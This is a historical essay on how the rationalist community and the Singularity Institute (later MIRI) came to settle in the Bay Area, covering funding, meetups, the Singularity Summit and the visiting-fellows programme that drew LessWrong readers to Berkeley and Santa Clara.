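# Migration to the San Francisco Bay Area and rationalist group houses

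## The people, the organisations and the region

The rationalist community is a loose body of people who gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, to improve their reasoning. Many of them also came to worry about advanced AI. The blogs had readers in many countries, but a large part of the community ended up in the San Francisco Bay Area. The migration began in February 2005, when the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on smarter-than-human AI, left the Atlanta area for Silicon Valley. By 2013 the institute and an offshoot of it had settled in and around Berkeley, along with many of the blogs' readers. A good number of them lived in group houses, which are houses or flats shared by unrelated adults who chose one another partly for common interests.

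### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until 2006 the purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary source. Sometime between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

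The fear rests on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) takes that argument as its starting point. If a machine became good enough at designing machines to improve itself, the improved version would find and make further improvements, and so on, until it far surpassed human intelligence. Good called this the "intelligence explosion"; later writers preferred "the Singularity", which gave the institute its name. The argument does not establish whether the result would be good or bad. The danger comes from combining it with Yudkowsky's point about morality, because people would then share the world with something much more capable than themselves whose goals need not match theirs. The community classes this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction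 or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute was looking for "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. He ended up writing mostly blog posts. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog on how to make beliefs more accurate despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases. It had a few dozen authors, but according to its *About* page most posts came from Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts, known as the Sequences, to start the community blog LessWrong, where readers could publish from 5 March. Most of the early migrants found one another through LessWrong.

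Insiders disagreed about whether the institute's detour into writing about rationality had been worth the effort. In *The Singularity Wars*, a guide to the tangle of organisations with "Singularity" in their names, Joshua Fox judged the writing a great success at bringing in committed people but a distraction as a strategy against AI risk. Fox had come to the institute in 2005 after stumbling on its website, and had assumed that others would do the same. A commenter who had read the institute's board minutes replied that writing about AI did bring in useful people, but not enough of them. Fox conceded the point. Because the institute chose to write about rationality, the migrants were readers of a blog about thinking well, and only some of them had any background in AI.

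In 2012 the institute handed its rationality work to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR, according to its *Mission*. That December the institute also sold the Singularity Summit, the yearly conference it had run since 2006, to Singularity University, an unrelated school for technology enthusiasts. The institute and the university agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between them. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI (2013) announced "a singular focus on research" along with the new name. MIRI is still in Berkeley and now campaigns for a halt to AI development until someone solves the problem of aligning AI with human values.

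### South Bay, San Francisco, Berkeley

The Bay Area is a ring of cities around San Francisco Bay. San Francisco is at the northern tip of the peninsula on the western side. Many of the tech firms are in the South Bay, the area around Santa Clara and Mountain View, and Stanford University is a few miles up the western shore. Berkeley, which has a University of California campus, faces San Francisco across the bay. Berkeley and neighbouring Oakland are the part of the East Bay relevant to the rationalists.

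The rail route from Berkeley to Mountain View also passes through San Francisco. In the years of the migration, a traveller could take BART, the regional metro, under the bay and through the city to Millbrae, then change to Caltrain, the commuter line that runs down the peninsula. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022) gives about 45 minutes for the ride between Berkeley and San Francisco. The whole journey took well over an hour each way, a long trip for a weeknight dinner.

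The first meetup for readers of the blog Overcoming Bias was held in Millbrae and was open to people who knew one another only from the blog. In *Bay Area Bayesians Unite*, from early 2008, Yudkowsky complained that he had no university colleagues to talk to and lived in "the echoing emptiness of, er, Silicon Valley". The blog had over 2,000 visitors a day, so some of them had to be nearby. He asked readers to vote for their closest city and promised a compromise, which turned out to be a Sichuan restaurant beside the Millbrae station, where two train lines meet. When the final notice, *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae Thu Feb 21 7pm* (2008), went up, 15 people had answered "definitely" and another 27 "maybe".

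Three years later, the readers had stopped looking for a midpoint. Sloan, in *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community*, reported that the monthly Berkeley meetup had grown from seven people to about forty in eight months, too many for anyone to make friends. The solution was to meet weekly in two places, on Wednesdays at a Starbucks in Berkeley and on Thursdays in Mountain View. Within two weeks San Francisco had its own group, and *San Francisco Meetup 4/4 7:00 PM* announced a meeting at a restaurant south of Market Street. Sloan did not give distance as a reason for any of these changes, but one reader who commented on the post rated possible San Francisco venues by the walk from the nearest BART station. A very short walk was fine, 10 to 15 minutes was so-so, and anything farther would cause "near-infinite amounts of akrasia", the community's word for failing to do what one has decided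 is best.

The region's rationalists remained geographically divided after this period. A former San Francisco resident wrote *PSA*, a post from after the Covid pandemic whose full title states that the community is in Berkeley and Oakland, not in "the Bay Area". According to the post, San Francisco loses rationalists to Berkeley as Boston or New York might, but faster because the move is easier. People from elsewhere think of the region as one place and learn otherwise only after they arrive. Some members then put up with terrible commutes to live near their friends. A San Francisco resident objected in the comments that the city has enough rationalists for its own community, as well as all the big AI companies, but agreed about the South Bay, saying that nearly everyone interesting had left. These are impressions from the 2020s. Better evidence for the years before 2013 is that readers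 split into three groups as soon as there were enough of them.

### The ideas already there

The newcomers arrived in a region where many people had plans to remake the world. In 2013 Julia Galef mapped these subcultures and the ideas that passed between them. She limited the map to the previous fifty years and to groups defined by an ideology, and she linked an idea to a group only if it was one of the group's defining features. For instance, she did not link yoga to entrepreneurs, because many entrepreneurs do yoga but it is not what defines them.

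Galef credited startup culture with the habit of trying things quickly, a useful corrective for rationalists, who in her view sometimes theorised endlessly. She traced an impatience with credentials and a desire to repair or replace broken systems to the first generation of computer hackers. One of her examples was the seasteaders, libertarians who hope to found new societies at sea because they believe a free market would produce better ones than history has. Another was MetaMed, a company that applied rationalist research methods to the medical literature. Michael Vassar had left the presidency of the Singularity Institute to found it.

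These circles also overlapped in person. Patri Friedman, a founder of the seasteading movement, also founded Tortuga, a planned community in Mountain View. Tortuga hosted the Thursday meetups, and *South Bay Less Wrong Meetup Saturday Feb 26th* shows that it had hosted at least one larger party before them. The transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, had even closer ties to the rationalists. Some of LessWrong's first users came from Yudkowsky's transhumanist mailing list of the early 2000s, according to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*.

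Rationalists also inherited practices and attitudes from the counterculture of the 1960s. Meditation had become common among them, mostly without its religious content. Galef saw less connection with the Human Potential movement, which began offering classes in role-play, primal screaming and group therapy at the Esalen Institute, south of San Francisco, in 1962. She thought the movement and the rationalists had developed independently, and that some of the movement's claims were plainly wrong. She placed more value on the local indifference to convention. A person could live on a boat, or raise children with a group of friends, and few neighbours would remark on it. Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert with about 50,000 visitors, brought all these groups together every summer. Galef wanted to include it on the map but gave up because she would have had to connect it to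 nearly everything.

Galef's selection omits communes, which is odd given that rationalists came to live in group houses. A reader noted in the comments that the "intentional community", a household or settlement whose members live together for a shared purpose, influenced both hackers and rationalists. The reader added that the idea is older than the 1960s but arguably reached the Bay Area through the counterculture. The intentional community is the nearest local precedent for the group house. Galef also left out drugs, for the same reason as Burning Man. Another reader found the selection suspiciously full of things that most people approve of.

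The newest group on the map was effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Its centre was arguably still Oxford, but two of its organisations had just moved west from New York. GiveWell evaluates charities, and Leverage Research hosted the first international Effective Altruism Summit in the summer of 2013. Galef thought the region suited them because local society expects successful people to do some good, so those who grow rich there are more likely than elites elsewhere to give to good causes.

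Galef's map describes what people found when they arrived in the Bay Area, as seen by someone who liked it. She did not offer it as an explanation of why the rationalists came. CFAR chose the Bay Area, she wrote, simply because MIRI was there and was its first fiscal sponsor, the established charity under whose legal status a new project can take donations. She noticed how well the area suited CFAR only over the next year and a half. The map may have drawn a few more people to the area. One reader suspected that the post would give anyone outside the Bay Area a burning urge to move there.

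### The record and the dates

Almost everything known about these years comes from people who took part, through their blog posts, long comment threads, online diaries, meetup notices and a few surveys. Journalists came later. Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* is a short wiki article on how the region became a hub (a city where enough people and organisations in one field live that others move there to join them). Five of its 23 references are Facebook posts.

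The written record overrepresents people who had a reason to write. Someone who came for a summer, enjoyed it and went home probably left no trace. There is also less writing from the years when the community had grown, because people who lived together had less need to write online. LessWrong was busiest from 2011 to 2013, but many core members stopped posting around 2013, partly because the physical community in the Bay Area had grown, according to the Alignment Forum.

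Official notices are more reliable, though not always precise. The institute's announcement of its 2005 move names Yudkowsky, Tyler Emerson and Michael Anissimov, but gives a month, February, only for Yudkowsky. The exact date in Timelines, 2 February, may therefore be the date of his arrival alone. Meetup notices often omit the year, but the weekday can help identify it. Sloan's Wednesday 23 March fits 2011, as does the Saturday in *Berkeley Monthly Meetup June 11th 7:00 PM*. *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup* gives no weekday, but it advertises a joint Overcoming Bias and LessWrong event featuring Vassar and the institute's summer interns, which suggests 2009. Notices also record what the organisers planned, and seldom who attended.

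| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2005 | The Singularity Institute moves from the Atlanta area to Silicon Valley | Timelines |
| 13 May 2006 | First Singularity Summit, at Stanford | Timelines |
| 21 February 2008 | First meetup of Overcoming Bias readers, in Millbrae | *Classic Sichuan in Millbrae Thu Feb 21 7pm* |
| 12 July 2009 (year inferred) | Readers meet the institute's interns at a house in Santa Clara | *Jul 12 Bay Area meetup* |
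| March 2011 (year inferred) | Separate weekly meetups start in Berkeley and Mountain View | Sloan |
| By June 2011 (year inferred) | The institute rents a commercial floor and a flat in Berkeley | *Berkeley Monthly Meetup June 11th 7:00 PM* |
| 2012 | CFAR begins as a separate organisation | CFAR |
| 30 January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | MIRI |
| By February 2013 | GiveWell completes its move from New York to San Francisco | Alignment Forum |

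## Why the Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley

The Singularity Institute left Atlanta for Silicon Valley hoping to "stay in better contact with donors" and to find new team members and collaborators, according to its notice of the move, which the Alignment Forum reproduces. The word "stay" suggests that some donors already lived in the region. The institute did not name any university or laboratory it wanted to be near.

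The Singularity Institute had very little money before the move. The contents of *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a bulletin it e-mailed to supporters every other month, include a challenge grant, the donors for March and April, and three items about volunteers. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article, says that a challenge grant raised $35,000 from July to October 2004. Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011) is a better guide to the finances. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no tie to the institute, went through its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 before deciding whether to donate. The institute had a balance of about $32,450 at the end of 2004, a few weeks before the move.

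### Who was in the Bay Area, and when

The notice dates only Yudkowsky's arrival ("since February"). The institute wrote that Tyler Emerson, the executive director, and Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, "are both located" in the Bay Area, which would be an odd way to describe people who had just arrived. It had announced both appointments in the spring of 2004, so the two may already have been living in California and working remotely for the Atlanta-based institute. If so, the 2005 relocation was mainly Yudkowsky moving to join them.

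Timelines takes its exact date of 2 February from the institute's news page. The institute would not have written "since February" on the second of the month, so it must have written or revised the wording later. The archived copy dates from February 2006, so Emerson and Anissimov arrived no later than that month. By April 2006 Emerson was taking press calls on a number with the area code for the peninsula south of San Francisco.

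The corporation may never have moved its legal domicile from Georgia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, has a San Francisco mailing address but still appears to list Georgia as the domicile.

### Peter Thiel's money

Peter Thiel had been chief executive of PayPal, the online payments company that eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002. By 2005 he was running Clarium Capital, a hedge fund in San Francisco. On 20 December 2005, ten months after Yudkowsky arrived, Thiel began matching donations to the institute, up to $100,000. By 19 February 2006, other donors had given enough for the institute to receive the full match. Thiel joined its board of advisers in the last week of the appeal. If he matched donations dollar for dollar, the institute raised $200,000 in two months.

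Thiel, and later his foundation, kept giving until 2015. Reinhart found a gift of $125,000 from Thiel in 2007. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 that year and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, bringing the total from the three donors to $323,000. Reinhart had expected to find many small donations from futurism enthusiasts and admitted, "I must have been out to lunch".

The best source for the years after that is Karnofsky (2011), a GiveWell founder's notes from a February 2011 interview with the institute's staff about their finances. The staff estimated that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000 in total.

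### The first Singularity Summit

Three months after joining the board of advisers, Thiel helped the institute find an audience through the Singularity Summit, a free one-day event in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the press release to a transhumanist mailing list and told readers to hurry because seats were going fast. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which studies the relationship between people and computers, hosted the event. Clarium Capital co-sponsored it with a San Francisco design studio and a student transhumanist club that two Stanford freshmen had started in 2004. Thiel gave a talk and moderated with Emerson.

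Other local speakers included the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had led the team that won a $2 million prize in a race for driverless cars. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter worked elsewhere, and the writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine as a life-size 3D image. An institute in Atlanta could have invited these people, but it would have had more trouble getting Stanford as the host and a hedge fund across the bay from Berkeley as a sponsor.

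The Summit did not always draw attention to the institute's own concern. Yudkowsky's topic was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit, but the keynote speaker was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who predicted that technological progress would make civilisation billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox called the Summit the institute's main publicity tool, a way to gain respectability by putting "geek heroes" on stage, but he thought it had always been off-topic. In 2011, Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people had spoken at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission.

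The Singularity Summit attracted people who were undecided about the institute. GiveWell (2010) did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, but it mentioned a plan to attend that year's Summit and encouraged interested readers to go too. GiveWell was still in New York, and the Summit was in San Francisco.

The Summit's later history suggests that it could also draw an audience outside Silicon Valley. After Stanford, the institute held it in San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009, where it was larger than in San Jose. The Summit returned to San Francisco in 2010, when it first made a surplus, and to New York in 2011. By late 2012 it was attracting about 1,000 people, according to the institute's description of itself in an announcement that IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, circulated.

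### Jobs in the tech industry

Silicon Valley also had well-paid work for supporters who could program, and some took such jobs in order to give the money away. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010) advertised a group for people who wanted relatively well-paid jobs and intended to donate a substantial part of their income to the institute or similar organisations. Mike Blume, a LessWrong reader, planned to support some of the institute's interns from a programmer's wage. However, the Lifeboat notice does not link the network to California, and a programmer in Seattle could donate just as easily.

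The same wages made it expensive for the institute to hire programmers. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more as a software developer, and expected the cost of recruiting first-rate programmers and academics to become a problem. In the comments, a reader from Connecticut said that programmer friends who had moved to San Francisco warned that anything under $90,000 a year would feel like subsistence. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, earned about $52,000, which another commenter said was not much in San Francisco, New York or even North Dakota.

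In early 2011, six years after the move, the staff told Karnofsky that Google had hired "a friend of the community" for a team working on general AI, and might hire another. Yudkowsky was going to a conference on general AI that Google was hosting that summer, where he hoped to meet people who might eventually join a team to build a safe AI. The institute's location was supposed to help it find such a team, but it was still only hoping for one.

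### The dispute over the cost of Silicon Valley

After reading its tax returns, Reinhart decided to donate, but also advised the institute to "consider relocating to a cheaper part of the planet." Reinhart reasoned that researchers would probably have to work for less than the market rate, so they might as well live where their money went further. The institute's reserves would not have covered a year's spending, and two employees had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009.

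Two LessWrong commenters later argued about the institute's location, sometime between 2011 and early 2013, since one mentioned an event of 2011 and the other described GiveWell as still in New York. The critic saw no compelling reason for the institute to be in one of the most expensive areas in the world. The critic argued that it did not develop software, that most of its staff were not computer scientists, and that it mainly produced philosophical essays. It could hold the Summit in Silicon Valley without having offices there. Most of its money came from a few large donors, the critic said, perhaps more from Thiel than from everyone else combined, and Thiel knew how to use the internet and could afford to fly. The critic added that even if the institute had to stay, Yudkowsky could live on a lower salary.

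The defender replied that no other place had so many people interested in the subject, including potential donors, critics and employees. The defender argued that donors to every kind of charity like to meet the people in charge, that companies still wanted their workers in one place, and that LessWrong's readers were flocking to meetups. Thiel, in the defender's view, would probably never have supported an institute in Atlanta and would not go on supporting one that left California. The defender also cited the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which moved from Florida to San Francisco in about 2007 and received several million dollars in gifts and grants within a year or two. The defender had no opinion on Yudkowsky's salary.

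The institute's income is the obvious test of all this, but a complete series across the move is hard to assemble. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has digitised figures from 2010 onwards. For 2005 it is possible to work out a minimum from Reinhart's notes. The return for that year implies a closing balance of $165,284, which is $132,834 more than the opening one, so the institute must have received at least that much. (The next return opens with only $95,105. Reinhart attributed the gap to spending that the institute had not fully entered, which would not affect the income.)

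| Period | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2004 | $35,000 | Challenge grant | *Singularity Institute* |
| 2005 | At least $132,834 | Income, worked out from the balances | Reinhart |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000, plus Thiel's match | Challenge fundraiser | Timelines |
| 2007 | $323,000 | Three largest individual gifts | Reinhart |
| 2009 | $631,794 | Gross receipts | Karnofsky |
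| 2010 | $914,898 | Revenue, including $756,002 in contributions | ProPublica |
| 2011 | $946,356 | Revenue, including $664,211 in contributions | ProPublica |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | Revenue, including $1,006,055 in contributions | ProPublica |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | Revenue, including $1,329,419 in contributions | ProPublica |

Income grew a great deal after the move. The timing fits the defender's guess about Thiel, who lived and worked in the region and made his first recorded gift within a year. Reinhart dated the marked rise in donations to 2006 and attributed it to big donors. The blogs cannot explain the start of that rise, because Overcoming Bias did not launch until November 2006.

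However, the institute's success might be due to Emerson rather than the move. When the institute appointed him in March 2004, it described his specialities as management, marketing and "relationship fundraising". Within about two years he had overseen the move, Thiel's first gift and the first Summit. A good fundraiser might have reached Thiel from Atlanta. But if Emerson already lived in the Bay Area when he took the job, his success is also a point in favour of the location. Because only one institute moved, and only once, Emerson's effect can't be separated from the location's. The defender also claims that Thiel would have stopped giving if the institute had left, but this was never tested because the institute stayed in the region.

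The critic was mostly right about the staff, whose work in early 2011 did not require them to be in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academic journals, and Vassar wanted to assemble experts to sort out the literature on subjects such as nutrition. The institute had backed one sizeable software project, OpenCog, which had 11 interns in the summer of 2008. Google paid for them, but through a program for open-source software in which students generally work from home. The case for staying therefore rested on employees the institute might want later. Its staff told Karnofsky that a project to build a safe AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, once they had the right groundwork and team.

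The critic exaggerated about the donors. Thiel's $250,000 was at most half of what the staff thought they had raised, and about a third of the contributions on the 2010 return. The critic's other example was Facebook, which moved to Palo Alto in 2004, a few months after it started, rather than staying in Massachusetts until 2011 as the critic claimed.

It is less clear whether rich donors need to live nearby. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, could afford to fly, and before he became a donor he spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found nobody. Distance did not deter him, but the people he wanted to question were in the Bay Area. In December 2010 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. Evans had come to the institute through its writing about AI, according to a comment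 on Fox's post. Timelines also cites a later MIRI survey of people who gave more than $3,000 in 2013, four of whom had discovered the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. These donors did not need to live nearby to discover the institute. However, the staff said that their visiting fellows programme, which brought people to live with them for a few months, had almost paid for itself in donations. They had an interest in saying so, but their claim is the most direct evidence that meeting people brought in money.

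In early 2011 the institute's four full-time employees earned a total of about $226,000 a year, and its fellows programme cost about $180,000. If moving to a cheaper city had cut both by a third, the institute would have saved about $135,000 a year, a large sum for an organisation that spent around $500,000. But it would have lost all of that if leaving had put off donors responsible for 18 per cent of its 2010 contributions. Thiel alone gave nearly twice that share. The institute depended on so few people that staying was the safer choice, even if the chance of offending any one of them was modest.

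The Wikimedia comparison adds little to this. Wikipedia was already one of the most visited websites in the world when its foundation moved, and large donors might have found it even if it had stayed in Florida. The Singularity Institute had nothing comparable to show them, and its revenue did not pass $1 million until 2012, seven years after the move. The defender agreed that Wikimedia's move had brought in the intended gifts, but still considered the new projects the money paid for largely a waste. The defender had first thought the foundation should just keep the servers running, and had since stopped donating.

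## How online readers became Bay Area residents

Mike Blume, the LessWrong reader who hoped to support the institute's interns from a programmer's wage, had been a doctoral student in particle physics at Santa Barbara. By 2010 he was living in the institute's house in Santa Clara as a visiting fellow. Visiting fellows were volunteers whom the institute housed and fed, usually for up to three months. Kaj Sotala, another fellow, interviewed him that May about how he had got there and published the interview as xuenay in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume went through every stage between reading a blog and settling in the Bay Area, though most people stopped somewhere along the way.

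### From a web comic to a leave of absence

Blume's roommate told him to read the web comic XKCD. The comic mentioned the link-sharing site reddit, where people were posting links to Yudkowsky's articles on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's writing on self-deception interested Blume, rather than anything about AI. Blume still considered himself a Christian, although he had been through the arguments and suspected that those for atheism were stronger. He had put off the conclusion because it scared him and a better argument might turn up. The articles persuaded him that he was fooling himself. He kept reading them and recommending them to friends, only vaguely aware that their author worked on AI for an institute.

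When LessWrong began accepting readers' posts in March 2009, Blume started writing there, mostly to ask questions. He wanted to know how to raise rationalist children, and how honest to be with people who wish us harm. Readers' votes made him one of the more highly ranked authors, which he enjoyed.

Blume met the institute's people when two of them, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, passed through Santa Barbara, where he lived, and Salamon proposed a meetup. The next day she talked with him about existential risk. She told him that because billions of people could die, someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it was in effect saving millions. Blume asked the physics office for a leave of absence and, within a few months of his first posts, moved to Santa Clara to help with the summer's fellows.

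Salamon's argument is an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the number of lives by the probability of saving them. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them all equals 6.8 million expected lives saved. The result depends on that probability, which a physics student had no obvious way to check. If the chance was one in a billion, the same calculation gives about seven lives, roughly as many as a good doctor might hope to save.

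A year later Blume was still taking the size of the danger on trust. In the xuenay interview he put the chance of extinction at about 60 per cent because people smarter than him seemed to think so. He called this "aumanncy", after Robert Aumann's theorem that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions, and know each other's conclusions, cannot agree to disagree. The theorem gives little support to an estimate shared among housemates, who probably got much of it from one another.

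The decision was less drastic than it sounds, because Blume was on a leave of absence and could return to physics in the autumn if the summer went badly. He never went back. He had chosen physics for the love of knowledge and still found that ideal beautiful, but he had come to think that other things "needed to be taken care of first".

### The two calls for fellows

Salamon could not visit every promising reader's town, so in December 2009 she put the invitation in writing. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon (2009) told LessWrong that 15 of its readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara, and that the institute (SIAI) would now take people all year round. She also sent a copy, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, to SL4, Yudkowsky's old transhumanist mailing list. That list can't have produced many applicants, since LessWrong users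 were already calling it dead.

The institute offered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but no stipend. A first stay would last between three weeks and three months. The institute might then invite people who proved useful to stay longer, with some pay. To apply, a reader sent a short email explaining why they were interested, what skills they had and what evidence supported this.

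Salamon had no salary to offer, so she appealed to recruits with the people they would work with and the cause they would serve. She wrote that working with this crowd had transformed her world and felt like learning to think. She required only three things: the ability to get things done, a serious wish to be rational, and a passion for reducing existential risk. She also listed fourteen optional traits, from dazzling brilliance at mathematics to a legal background. The last two could fit almost anyone: competence in some field the institute hadn't realised it needed, and any useful difference from the typical LessWrong reader.

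Salamon also addressed people who had ruled themselves out. More than one brilliant person, she said, had never contacted the institute for fear of not being "good enough", and "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it". She asked readers to let the institute be the one to say no, since reading one more application takes little effort and missing a capable applicant is a large loss. This reasoning is sound for the institute, but it leaves out the harm a rejection can do to the applicant. Recruiters have continued to worry about people ruling themselves out. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, written for a much more selective programme, is partly an attempt to stop promising people from giving up when they see the odds.

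The institute had caused some of the timidity. Around 2002 Yudkowsky had written a description of the programmers he would need to build a safe AI, and readers remembered it as saying that the best on the planet might not be good enough. Several commenters on Salamon's call said that this description had put them off. Yudkowsky replied that it was about the final team that would write the AI, not everyone who might work for the institute, and conceded that it needed updating. He added that Salamon and the people around Michael Vassar could work with a much wider range of people than he could. One of the discouraged readers said they had applied that day.

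Salamon also tried to have the kind of private conversation with others that had influenced Blume. An 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills to develop to be useful in a few years. Salamon publicly suggested practising weighing evidence, learning mathematics or programming, learning to deal with people, and finishing things, but told the teenager not to rely on this advice and to email her instead. In her experience, people made much better decisions about reducing existential risk when they talked them over with others. Another commenter wanted more of this discussion in public, so that shy readers could follow it without writing to anyone.

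The informal process made applying easy, but some emails were missed or went unanswered. Early on, 19 readers had emailed Salamon, and one message had gone to her spam folder. Its sender, who had spent a good while overcoming the diffidence she was writing about, got an answer only after asking about the email in the comments. Another reader wrote on 10 January and later complained that they were still waiting for a reply. Someone with a doctorate in pure mathematics, who was wondering whether to leave academia to work on existential risk, had sent several emails and heard nothing. Other readers encouraged the mathematician to try again, but an applicant who already doubted they were good enough could easily have taken the silence as a rejection.

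In May 2010 Salamon posted another call, this time for last-minute summer applications, and said that people could also apply for the autumn. The minimum stay was now a week, so someone with an ordinary job could come during a holiday. The list of desired qualities was shorter than before and put more weight on temperament. She wanted people who could find useful work for themselves and others in an unstructured environment, and people with "an open heart" who were good at creating community. She told readers not to be intimidated, but wrote in the same sentence that the institute contained most of the smartest people she had ever met.

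Salamon also described the institute as having "major gaps" that a newcomer might notice and fill. This probably appealed to people who doubted themselves more than reassurance would have, because it gave them a reason to think the institute needed them. Readers also helped with the recruiting. They had earlier upvoted Blume for posting, and they now upvoted people who announced in the comments that they had applied and were thus offering to leave home. One commenter took these upvotes to be the community's way of encouraging others.

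A commenter also objected to the May call's boldest claim, that the institute was working on the world's most important task. The commenter asked for evidence that the institute could be confident of improving the future at all, and that its work would do more good than spending the same resources on something else. A defender replied that nobody could guarantee success, but that if unfriendly AI really was a threat, hardly anyone else was taking it seriously. The defender gave a reason to think the work was neglected but no estimate of how likely it was to help, which Blume would also have needed in Santa Barbara.

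### Readers who could not take a month off

The lack of pay excluded people the institute would have liked to have. The commenter ciphergoth replied to the December call that it was hard to take an unpaid month off work. Salamon asked whether ciphergoth was otherwise the sort of person the institute was looking for. Ciphergoth said possibly, having worked as a programmer, published papers, organised events and gained a decent grasp of mathematics and philosophy, but added, "unfortunately I have a mortgage to pay". Salamon explained that the institute was trying to get as much as it could for each donor's dollar, and ciphergoth did not hold it against them.

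University timetables made it hard for others to come. A doctoral student in statistics at Iowa State did not expect a long enough block of free time for a year and a half. Salamon thought the programme would still be running then, but urged the student to come sooner because the institute was getting high returns on people's time. Another doctoral student hoped to work on a personal AI project at the institute after graduating, instead of in their father's basement. Salamon replied that fellows should do whatever most reduced existential risk, and that this was unlikely to be a project someone was already attached to.

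The terms therefore favoured people with few obligations and no fixed plans. Even a teenager without a diploma could start a conversation about the offer, but an experienced programmer with a mortgage could not accept it. Salamon also offered visits of one to seven days in the guest room to people who could pay their own way, but someone who could not afford a month without wages would still have had to buy a flight.

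### Settling or going home

In the summer of 2009, a programmer from Sweden used the vacation from their day job to spend five weeks with the institute, despite having worried about not being talented enough. By December they had been back in the Santa Clara house for about three weeks, mainly to look for a software job in the Bay Area, and seemed to have found one. They planned to donate some of their wages. In a comment on Salamon's call, they wrote that their biggest regret was having read the blogs for so long before getting in touch.

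Another reader wondered whether people would soon apply to the programme just to get into the Silicon Valley job market, and thought that would be fine. According to Salamon, the institute had an informal career network for people who wanted to earn money and give it away, and Peter Platzer, a donor, was offering them job coaching. She expected someone to formalise the network soon, so this was probably the network that the Lifeboat Foundation advertised in 2010. One commenter joked that finding people good jobs and then asking for a tenth of their income would make the institute look even more like a cult, but was "totally OK" with it.

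Blume settled in much the same way. Over the summer he had helped with a paper and concluded that others were better at writing them. He then took over the house's computers, but once he had set up the network, the remaining work was mostly maintenance. "But we can always use money", he told xuenay. He was building the public side of a website in the sunroom for Rolf Nelson, whose start-up collected good and bad reviews of popular science books. He hoped the experience would get him a steady job as a software developer that paid enough to feed and house two or three full-time interns.

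Salamon put a fellow's living costs at somewhat less than $1,000 a month, so supporting three interns for a full year would have cost a little under $36,000. That is a large part of a programmer's after-tax pay, but a single man living cheaply in a shared house might have managed it. Blume had come to Santa Clara as a guest of the institute's donors, and he now meant to become a donor himself so that other readers could come too.

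Other visitors enjoyed themselves and went home. Thomas Colthurst spent a month with the institute in the summer of 2010 and answered his friends' questions about it on his website. He wrote that he liked it and that the worst part was the sourdough bread. He had helped with whatever needed doing that week, such as proofreading, teaching someone to program in C and preparing for the Singularity Summit. He thought it might be too early for a given individual to worry about the singularity, but almost certainly not for society as a whole. Someone who believes this can return to an ordinary job with a clear conscience, whereas Blume had drawn a conclusion about his own life.

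A visitor who stayed for two weeks in 2010 compared the experience to one long LessWrong meetup. The visitor found the house a good place to write because everyone there considered writing for LessWrong a worthwhile use of time. The visitor left with no intention of changing careers, and planned to do as well as possible in the fields they most enjoyed and give some of the proceeds to work on existential risk. But the visitor was now "in the network" and would find it easier to contribute if an opportunity arose.

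The institute had little reason to regret such departures, since a donor with a good salary in another city could be more valuable to it than another volunteer in the house. Salamon described the stays as a way to explore possibilities and build relationships as well as finish projects. Her colleagues later told Karnofsky that the programme had nearly paid for itself in donations.

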